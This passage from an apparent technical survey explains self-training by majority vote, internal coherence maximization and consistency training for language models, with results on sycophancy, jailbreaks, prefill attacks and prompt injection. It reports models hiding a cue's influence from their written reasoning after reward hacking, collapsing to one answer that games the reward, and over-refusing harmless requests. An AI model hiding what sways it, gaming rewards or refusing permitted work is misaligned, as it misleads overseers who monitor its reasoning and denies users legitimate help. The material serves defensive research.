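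Ding's theory explains the effect of set size with two kinds of parameter. Some affect the answer to one problem, and others shift the answers to all of them, for instance towards a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameters receive it from every problem. A larger set therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In the version with two answers and three votes, a small shared bias can grow only while the model gives its favoured answer less than about 79% of the time, so a model that starts out more confident than that should not collapse.

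In a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction and caused it by restoring that direction. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the theory's predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Shared parameters let unrelated errors cancel early in training but can later amplify a shared error. Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to show which effect is stronger over hundreds of steps.

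Whether training stays stable also depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' tests on the full dataset, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found only one stable combination, a mathematics-specialised Qwen model trained on mathematics. He and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the ones that took longer to collapse gained more from training on correct answers. A short training run using votes could therefore help developers choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning.

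### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues kept 1% of DAPO as a labelled validation set, which was enough to identify a stopping point close to the peak on every test. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, ranked either by true accuracy or by how strongly the votes agreed. Both versions avoided collapse for three passes through the data and performed about as well as training on the full set with correct answers. Selecting problems by agreement requires no labels, which makes this their most practical result.

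Another option is to take all the votes from the original model and keep them fixed. A model that answers "0" to everything then no longer earns full reward. Shafayat and colleagues found that this stabilised training without reducing performance much. But Wilson and colleagues measured a much weaker push in the right direction from fixed votes than from fresh ones, although both were almost equally accurate. Fixed votes are probably safer for a long run and fresh ones better for a short run.

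Several methods make it harder for a model to gain reward by repeating the same answer. *Co-rewarding* adds votes on rephrased versions of each question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks the direct update to the final answer, so training changes only the reasoning before it. A bonus for varied answers can also help, but in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answering multiple-choice questions needed a larger bonus to recover from collapse than to avoid it. Ding's small Transformer stopped giving one answer to everything when given a bonus for variety, but it then collapsed in another way and its accuracy still suffered.

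Other methods are more selective about which votes to trust. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when a vote looks unreliable, and matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the samples to rule out unlikely answers. Neither method can catch an error that the model makes confidently and consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can catch some of these errors by checking the votes with an external tool, but it then no longer relies on agreement alone.

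### Labels that predict one another

Voting compares answers to a single question. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for agreement across thousands of different questions. Each is a claim to label true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". ICM gives a complete set of labels the score

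α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To compute mutual predictability, the method gives a pretrained model all the labelled examples but one and has it assign a probability to the remaining example's label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the log probabilities. The weight α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A.

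One of Wen and colleagues' examples has four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Labelling the first two true and their reverses false is logically consistent. It also fits what the model already associates with "harmless", so each label helps to predict the others.

ICM can't try every possible set of labels, so it starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises them one at a time. It gives each new example the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally accepts a worse score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. The model then trains on the finished labels with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so relations between answers influence the labels, but the final objective is pointwise.

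The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

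The third row makes a comparison with fairly noisy human data, because only one person labeled each training example, while the test used the majority label from four people. On the gender task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, then used that reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model gave the resulting assistant about the same average score as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

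Like the model that always answers "0", ICM can settle on giving every example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict. Without the penalty for contradictions, this happened almost every time on the helpfulness task but rarely on the misconceptions. The pretrained model that scores the labels also stays fixed during the search, so it can't drift towards easier agreement as a model trained on its own fresh votes can.

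*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets ICM and related methods as favouring the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. On this account, coherence works best when it guides how a model generalises from some supervised labels, because the labels alone allow too many ways to generalise.

ICM can find only concepts that are already present and salient in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include that rule. They therefore expect that people will still write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

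## How is a model trained to answer alike when irrelevant parts of the prompt change?

The usual method is to record the model's answer to a clean prompt, then fine-tune the model to give that answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion. A variant trains the model's internal states, rather than its words, to match across the two prompts. Both methods have made models harder to sway and harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but they can make a model refuse harmless requests or ignore correct hints.

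### From altered images to altered prompts

The idea comes from classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when rotated, so a classifier should treat both versions alike, and developers can train it to do so without knowing the correct label. Researchers call this consistency regularisation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trace their work in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* to two such methods from 2020. One trained models to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy, and the other trained image networks to produce similar internal activations for different versions of a picture.

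For language models, the change to the prompt is usually some added text. Pres and colleagues call the required relation an invariance, meaning that a certain change to the input should not change the output.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied the idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. A hint from the user can change both the answer and the reasoning, usually without the model mentioning the hint. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works like this, using one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about oil spills:

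1. Give the model the clean prompt. GPT-3.5 reasons that oil spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, and picks A.
2. Add a cue that favours a randomly chosen option. Here the user suggests that the answer is B. Without further training, GPT-3.5 now argues that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and picks B.
3. Fine-tune the model on the cued prompt paired with the response from step 1.

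In symbols, training minimises

loss = −E[log π(y | x_cued)], with y drawn from π₀(· | x_clean)

where π₀ is the model before this training. The method needs no answer key, so if A were wrong, training would still teach the model to say A.

The loss is smallest when the model gives each response to the cued prompt with the same probability as it originally did to the clean prompt. If the model picks A 70% of the time without the cue, BCT teaches it to pick A 70% of the time with the cue. BCT therefore doesn't penalise randomness, unlike the score for matching answers in the Ana and Ben example.

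BCT enforces a relation between two prompts, but its targets stay fixed during training, so its objective is pointwise, like that of other supervised fine-tuning. Fixed targets also prevent the collapse seen with majority voting. However, the loss doesn't stop the answers to clean prompts from changing, so trainers usually mix in ordinary examples. Chua and colleagues used general instructions, answered by the same model, for half of their training data.

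They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples with one type of cue, a suggested answer, in dozens of wordings and at different places in the prompt. They then tested it on new datasets with cues that always favoured a wrong option. The table shows, for most cues, how many percentage points more often the model chose that option than without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained on its own answers to prompts without cues.

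| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marks the wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt includes an argument for the wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two answers to be judged swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

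BCT cut the effect of the trained cue by 86% and of the other cues by 37% on average. It did not reduce the effect of answer order, perhaps because there is no cue text to ignore. This case also has no clean prompt, since the answers have to come in some order. BCT also failed to make answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question. Training against one irrelevant feature therefore helps with some others, but does not teach the model to ignore irrelevant features in general.

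BCT can also reduce errors that are hard to spot in a single response. When a prompt cued GPT-3.5 toward a wrong answer about what would strengthen economic growth, the model chose "a falling stock of capital goods" and argued that firms might be investing in more efficient technology. A judge who can't check the facts might accept such an argument. Chua and colleagues found that internally coherent arguments for the cued answer made up 27% of GPT-3.5's responses in one test and 15% after BCT.

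Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. Some later methods match less of the response or train on the model's own responses. For example, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) addresses the risk that a model will stop mentioning a cue that still influences it, and *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the model's own responses in training against jailbreaks.

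### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches what happens inside the model before it starts to respond. A Transformer represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

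For example, a clean prompt might be "What is 2+2?", and the cued version might put a claim that a maths expert usually answers 5 before the same question. The question's activations in the cued prompt can carry information about the expert, even though its words are unchanged. ACT trains the model to process the question as if that information were absent.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether this could help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on clean prompts and copied them over its activations on the cued prompts. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at only one layer raised the share to 65%.

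ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations itself, by minimising

loss = average over t and l of ‖h(x_cued)ₜ,ₗ − sg(h₀(x_clean)ₜ,ₗ)‖²

Here h(x)ₜ,ₗ is the list of activations at token position t and layer l, and h₀ is the same quantity in the model before training. The squared double bars mean that the loss subtracts the two lists, squares each difference and adds up the results. For the lists (1, 2) and (1, 4), the squared distance is 4.

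The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the clean activations as constants, so training can move the cued activations towards the clean ones but not the reverse. If both could move, the model could reduce the distance by making its activations the same for every prompt, which would destroy the information it needs to answer.

The average covers only the tokens in the longest ending the two prompts share, which here is the whole question. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, training became unstable. Using only the shared ending makes ACT weaker against text added at the end of a prompt, because the shared ending may then be little more than a closing marker.

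Activation consistency training (ACT) uses only prompts, not responses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies the same squared distance to models that reason at length. Its method computes the clean activations once and stores them, so each training step processes only the cued prompt.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues compared the methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its extended reasoning turned off. They took the training questions from the same three datasets as Chua and colleagues, and the user in the prompts preferred a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

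One baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other was DPO, with the model's response to the clean prompt as preferred and its response to the cued prompt as rejected. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Untrained | Old responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
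| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

On the three larger Gemma models, ACT and BCT each added roughly 10 to 12 points. The Gemini model already resisted most suggestions before this training, so it had less room to improve. BCT still added about three points, but ACT's gain was within the margin of error.

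DPO worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. One possible reason is that Gemini often gave the same answer to both prompts, so DPO lowered the probability of responses that were already right.

Training on the old responses reduced general ability the most. Gemini's accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after it was trained to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 89.1% after BCT and 87.8% after ACT. This is good evidence against training a strong model on a much weaker model's answers, but it's an extreme case.

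### Results on jailbreaks

A jailbreak hides or reframes a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Consistency training uses the plain request as the clean prompt and the model's own refusal as the target. Irpan and colleagues built jailbroken versions of requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, a model that answered the plain request would learn to comply with both versions, and *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports that consistency training can amplify some kinds of bad behaviour.

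They measured attack success on two sets of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They used two other sets, made up of harmless requests that look harmful, to check whether the model had begun to refuse too much. The last two columns show Gemini 2.5 Flash's average result on each pair of sets.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded, ClearHarm | Attacks that succeeded, average | Harmless requests answered, average |
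|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. DPO had almost the same effect. Adding ACT to BCT made little difference, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless requests answered.

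Ordinary users would probably see fewer mistaken refusals than these figures suggest, because the harmless requests were chosen to look dangerous. Every training target was a refusal, so the model had no examples of suspicious-looking requests that it should answer. Irpan and colleagues expect adding such examples would fix the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own.

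Training on old responses worked much better here than on sycophancy, probably because the responses came from a recent model. Models trained this way let through about seven percentage points more attacks than models trained with BCT, but answered about ten points more of the harmless requests. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT had the better balance, letting through 14.7% of attacks and answering 91.2% of harmless requests, compared with 11.8% and 76.6% for old responses. These results don't show that fresh targets are always better. The harmless tests also contain only 191 prompts in total, so moderate differences between methods are uncertain.

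ACT reduced attack success less than BCT but usually caused fewer mistaken refusals. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut attack success from 57.9% to 19.1%, while the share of harmless requests answered rose slightly, from 83.9% to 85.4%. On Gemma 3 27B, attack success fell less, from 66.0% to 47.5%, again without more mistaken refusals. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall, partly because its targets stay current as developers change how they want the model to respond. BCT is also easier to implement, since it doesn't need access to activations.

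### Matching attention or MLP states

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that match other internal quantities. Each Transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

MLP consistency training compares the values inside the MLP on the two prompts. For lists of values m on the clean prompt and m̃ on the cued one, the loss is

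1 − (m̃ · m) / (‖m̃‖ ‖m‖)

averaged over layers and shared tokens. It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The MLP's own weights stay frozen, so the model can reduce the loss only by changing what attention passes to it.

Attention consistency training compares where the model looks. For each token, each attention head spreads its weight over the token itself and the tokens before it, and these weights add up to one. If P and Q are the weights on the two prompts and M is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

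½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

This is 0 when the weights match, and it stays finite even if a head gives a token zero weight in one prompt but not the other.

Gautam and colleagues trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. On MMLU, the share of the original bias that remained was 3% after ACT, 9% after matching attention, 10% after matching MLP states, and 95% after BCT. This conflicts with the earlier finding that BCT and ACT are about equally good at reducing sycophancy. Tuning may partly explain the difference, since Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method.

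All the methods worked much less well when users expressed opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. Before training, the models agreed with the user 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. After training, they agreed between 78% and 84% of the time on average, depending on the method. BCT had the lowest average, mostly because of one model, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%. A model can therefore learn to ignore "I think the answer is B" and still change its stated opinions to match Ana's or Ben's.

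Matching attention also lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%, while BCT and matching MLP states didn't help. But matching attention raised the rate from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training and supplied only 65 usable training prompts.

### Failures with no clean state to match

Gautam and colleagues also tried the methods on four other kinds of failure. The results depended mainly on whether the clean prompt produced a useful internal state to copy.

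In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response so that it starts by agreeing to a harmful request. Those words come after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with and without the attack, and the internal methods have nothing to correct. BCT compares the model's output at the positions the attack affects. It reduced the extra compliance caused by the attack from 52% and 36% to zero on the two models tested, although its training also included a small number of ordinary refusals.

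Long conversations cause a similar problem. Gemma 3 27B starts to write responses that resemble distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. After 20 rejections on ordinary chat prompts, 62% of its responses scored as highly distressed. BCT, which trained it to give calm responses like those it gives to the original question, reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. Matching activations gives the model little guidance about how to respond, because most of the conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt.

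Another test used a string of harmless biographical facts that leads a model to adopt a persona, sometimes that of a dictator or fictional villain. Training with BCT on a single persona prevented this for all 44. Matching MLP states also prevented it but made the model's answers worse when the facts described a harmless person. ACT and matching attention only partly prevented it.

The last kind of failure can arise when developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples with a system prompt that describes the harm, so that the bad behaviour mostly appears only under that prompt. When Gautam and colleagues restored such a prompt, between 29% and 40% of responses from three models were misaligned. They then used BCT to train the models to respond with the prompt as they had without it. The rate fell to nearly zero and stayed low for most paraphrases of the prompt.

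Gautam and colleagues therefore suggest matching internal states when the cue is a removable part of the prompt, and matching outputs when the problem develops over the whole response or conversation. This fits their results, but Irpan and colleagues found that matching outputs can also work very well for removable cues.

Training against one failure sometimes affected another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT trained only on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy to 42% of its original level, even though jailbreak success barely changed, from 49% to 51%. It also lowered the average frustration score from 4.5 to 0.8 on a ten-point scale. Matching MLP states to reduce sycophancy raised the frustration score to 5.9.

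Gautam and colleagues also conclude that BCT against frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. But their paper gives the same two figures elsewhere as refusal rates, which would mean that the model became safer, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

### Do the methods change the model differently?

Matching outputs (BCT) and matching activations (ACT) had different effects on Gemma 3 4B, although they reduced sycophancy about equally. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses and found that the activations for the clean and cued prompts moved further apart during BCT, while BCT's loss hardly fell during ACT.

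This is good evidence that the methods make different changes, though some of the difference may be superficial. BCT's loss depends on every word of the target response, so a model could learn to resist the cue without becoming much more likely to produce that exact wording.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the test with all four losses. Training on any of the internal losses tended to lower the others, while BCT mostly lowered its own. In the middle layers, the average changes that the three internal methods made to the activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.79, but they were nearly unrelated to the change made by BCT. These measurements don't show how BCT works when it succeeds, because they came from Gemma 3 4B, where BCT had not reduced sycophancy on MMLU in this set of experiments.

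Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found more similarity between training methods. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, using the same 1,213 questions. They examined a circuit of attention heads known to carry the cue's influence to the answer. After training with any of the methods, resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

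The training had therefore weakened the cue's influence without removing the circuit. In Gemma, the effects of BCT, ACT and attention matching all came mainly from layers before the circuit. In Llama, about a quarter of BCT's effect came from later layers. So the methods can change activations in different directions and still weaken the same route from cue to answer.

### When the cue is right

Most tests of consistency training use only wrong hints, so a model that ignores every hint gets a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without a hint, then added a hint suggesting either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, both rates fell sharply and by about the same amount.

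When the user's hint is right and the model's answer without the hint is wrong, BCT's loss trains the model to repeat the wrong answer. This happened for 144 of the 239 training questions on which Gemma received a correct hint. Correcting the targets with an answer key didn't solve the problem, because it also weakened the model's resistance to wrong hints.

How well the training worked also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question, and the methods worked well when the test cue came before the answer options. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it. Running BCT with cues in several positions made it work on cues at the end too, but on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the start.

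These models are small and gave only a letter as their answer, so larger models that reason first may be better at telling good hints from bad ones. But the objective doesn't reward them for doing so. BCT and ACT are best suited to cues that should never affect the answer, such as the disguise around a harmful request. A user's suggestion is harder to classify because it sometimes contains information the model lacks.

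## Should the whole response match, or only its outcome?

Matching only the outcome lets a model mention a misleading cue, which is useful if developers want to read its reasoning. Matching the whole response also covers behaviour that nobody thought to measure, but it teaches the model not to mention the cue, even when the cue still affects the answer. Whole-response matching seems to work better when the model learns from responses it has just written than when it imitates stored ones.

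### What copying the clean answer teaches

The model's answer to a clean prompt never mentions a cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) makes that answer more likely on the cued prompt and makes other responses less likely, such as "the user suggests B, but the evidence favours A". If the model learns to stop mentioning the cue more thoroughly than it learns to ignore it, the cue will still influence its answers without appearing in its reasoning. Researchers call this obfuscation, and it is a problem for developers who read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

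The model in the original BCT experiments rarely mentioned cues even before training, so BCT could do little to reduce its openness about them. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that gave the cued answer and found that, for most types of cue, no model mentioned the cue. When a user had suggested the answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned this 4% of the time before BCT and never afterwards.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training after BCT rewards the model for following cues. They ran BCT on Llama 3.1 8B with two types of cue, then used reinforcement learning that deliberately rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The table shows averages over cues that BCT had not used.

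| Stage | Responses swayed by the cue | Swayed responses that mention it | All responses swayed without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| After BCT | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Flawed reward, no BCT | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| BCT, then flawed reward | over 99% | 1% | 99% |

Before the model was trained on the flawed reward, BCT had reduced hidden influence because the model followed so few cues. But BCT did not stop the model from later learning to follow them, and almost none of its responses then revealed the cues' influence. After the same training, a model that had first learned to admit a cue's influence was swayed without mentioning the cue in only 6% of its responses. The flawed reward was an extreme case, so ordinary training need not produce a rate close to 99%.

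### Matching a rate

Rate matching consistency training (RMCT) compares only a chosen property of the responses, such as whether the final answer is the one the cue suggests. Imran, Gupta and colleagues introduced it in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. A classifier T gives a response 1 if it has the property, or trait, and 0 if it doesn't. Training then works as follows:

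1. Sample N responses to the clean prompt and N to the cued prompt.
2. Find the share of responses with the trait on each prompt, p_clean and p_cued.
3. Give each response y to the cued prompt the reward −(p_cued − p_clean) × (T(y) − p_cued).
4. Update the model with GRPO and a KL penalty, then repeat with new questions.

Suppose the model picks option B 30% of the time on the clean prompt and 70% of the time when the user suggests B. The gap is 0.4. A cued response that picks B gets a reward of −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, and one that picks something else gets 0.4 × 0.7 = +0.28. The two rewards differ by the gap. The bonus is larger than the penalty because fewer responses receive it, and the rewards average zero over all the cued responses.

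With a gap of 0.05 between the rates, the rewards would differ by only 0.05. But GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread within the group, which here is proportional to the gap, so the updates depend only on the gap's direction and don't weaken as the rates converge. Even with 128 samples per prompt, measurements of two equal rates can easily differ by several percentage points by chance, so updates near the end of training may mostly reflect noise.

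Rate matching is a relational objective because each response's reward depends on the other responses to both prompts. Training reduces the squared gap between the rates on the two prompts, and no fixed score for single responses can reproduce this. Like BCT, rate matching doesn't penalise randomness, since a model that tosses a coin for every user has equal rates on both prompts.

An objective that compares only outcomes doesn't score the reasoning, so "The user suggests B, but the evidence favours A" earns the same reward as "The evidence favours A". Training can still affect the reasoning indirectly. If nearly all the responses that mention the user's suggestion also follow it, penalising those that follow it will make mentions rarer too. Imran and colleagues therefore recommend choosing traits that concern outcomes, but caution that even this doesn't guarantee honest reasoning.

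The method can also work without a clean prompt by using the average rate over all the prompts as the target. If a model tells Ana 90% of the time that few jobs would be lost, but tells Ben this only 10% of the time, training pulls both rates towards 50%. This would remove the influence of the user's politics, although Ana and Ben would still often get different answers by chance.

One weakness is that the clean rate can change during training, because it comes from the model being trained. A model that always answers D satisfies the objective perfectly, since its rates are identical on both prompts. Imran and colleagues describe an optional anchor, a second reward that holds the clean rate near its starting value, but did not use it in their experiments. They expected little drift because they had picked the cued option at random from the wrong ones, and accuracy on clean prompts did not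 change significantly. But when Gupta and colleagues used rate matching without the anchor, Gemma 2 2B ended up answering D on 54% of uncued questions. This made it look more resistant to cues than it was, since a model that favours D will often disagree with a cue for another letter. A version trained with the anchor showed no such strong preference.

### Does the model still mention the cue?

Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, both of which reasoned before answering. They trained with one type of cue, an argument for a wrong option that the user claims to have read somewhere. They tested the models with this cue and five others on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions.

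The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the cued answer with the cue but not without it. The mention rate is the share of those switched responses that contain text that would make no sense if the cue were absent. The table shows how each rate changed from the original model.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, rate matching | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
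| Switching, trained cue | Fell most | Fell | Fell most | Fell |
| Switching, other cues | Fell | Fell about equally | No significant change | Fell |
| Mentions, trained cue | Fell | No significant fall | Fell | Fell |
| Mentions, other cues | Fell | No significant fall | Fell | Rose |

BCT did badly on GPT-OSS mainly because it increased switching in response to one of the other cues, a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation as if the model had given it. Control runs of BCT without cues left the mention rate near its original level, so the consistency objective caused the drop in mentions. When training used two types of cue instead of one, rate matching also reduced mentions somewhat, though much less than BCT.

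The size of the effect on switching is less certain. In the released logs, Llama's switch rate on the trained cue fell from 65% to about 14% at the middle of three learning rates. Gupta and colleagues repeated this training twice, and the rate fell only to about 36%. On the other cues, the rate after training was 32% in the logs. In the repeat, it was 38% and 31% for the two trained models, compared with 42% for the original model.

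Chance also inflates these figures. The models answered only 10% to 18% of the clean questions correctly, so they were often guessing. A model that guesses evenly among five options picks the cued one 20% of the time with or without the cue. With one response to each prompt, it would appear to switch to the cued option on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions, although the cue had no effect. A switch rate of 14% may therefore reflect little real influence from the cue.

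The same problem affects the mention rate, because a model that switched by chance has no influence to mention. As training removes real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, so the mention rate should fall even without obfuscation. This could explain part of the drop in mentions under BCT on the trained cue, where BCT reduced switching more than rate matching did. It explains Llama's results on the other cues less well, because there the two methods reduced switching about equally but only BCT significantly reduced mentions.

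Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more compute. It reduced switching with 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 examples. But it used roughly four times as much compute, because sampling 128 responses to each of two prompts for 64 questions takes 16,384 responses, compared with 4,096 for BCT when ordinary instructions made up half its data.

In the letter-only tests by Gupta and colleagues, rate matching reduced cue following from 56% to 4% on questions that Llama got right without a cue, while BCT reduced it to 35%. Rate matching also depended less on where the cue appeared. When the cue was at the end of the prompt, it still removed 62% of Llama's cue following, while activation matching (ACT) had little effect.

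### Learning from the model's own responses

BCT has another possible weakness, which is that its target responses are fixed before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model writes a fresh response to the cued prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The training signal at token t is

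δₜ = log π(yₜ | x_cued, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | x_clean, earlier tokens)

Training pushes δ down. If the model gave the answer "B" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, δ is ln 6, or about 1.8, and "B" becomes less likely. Added up over a response and averaged over many responses, δ equals

KL(π(· | x_cued) ‖ π₀(· | x_clean))

This is the usual KL penalty with the cue removed from the reference model's prompt and no other reward. BCT minimises the same divergence in the opposite direction, up to a constant. The two objectives therefore have the same ideal solution, but the methods differ in which text the model trains on.

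A model may begin its reasoning with "the user did some research and is confident". BCT gives it no practice in recovering from that opening, because no stored clean answer contains it. On-policy training provides that practice because the teacher scores whatever the model writes. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same advantage over fine-tuning on fixed refusals.

Training can also match probabilities without generating new responses. *RAISED* (2026) protects AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. At each position in a clean run, it stores the original model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, not just the token chosen. The agent then learns to reproduce those probabilities when its input contains planted instructions. These probabilities provide more information per token than BCT does, but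 the agent still trains only on stored text.

Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with offline fine-tuning, which was BCT in the first two tests. The table shows averages over three models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the set of models differs somewhat between tasks.

| Test | Original model | Offline fine-tuning | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the user's wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
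| Fixed jailbreaks that succeeded | 35% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Adaptive jailbreaks that succeeded | 97% | about 5% | near 0% |

Some of the remaining 8.1% are ordinary mistakes that happen to match the user's suggestion. Subtracting how often the model picks that option without a suggestion leaves an effect of only 1% to 3% with on-policy training, about half the effect after offline fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

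Fixed jailbreaks were too weak to distinguish the methods. The adaptive test used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. After BCT, attacks succeeded on 12% of requests for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. On GPT-OSS 20B the two defences were about equally effective, but BCT caused many more mistaken refusals. The paper's abstract implies an average attack success rate of 13% after BCT, but its results section gives 5%, so the exact size of on-policy training's advantage is unclear.

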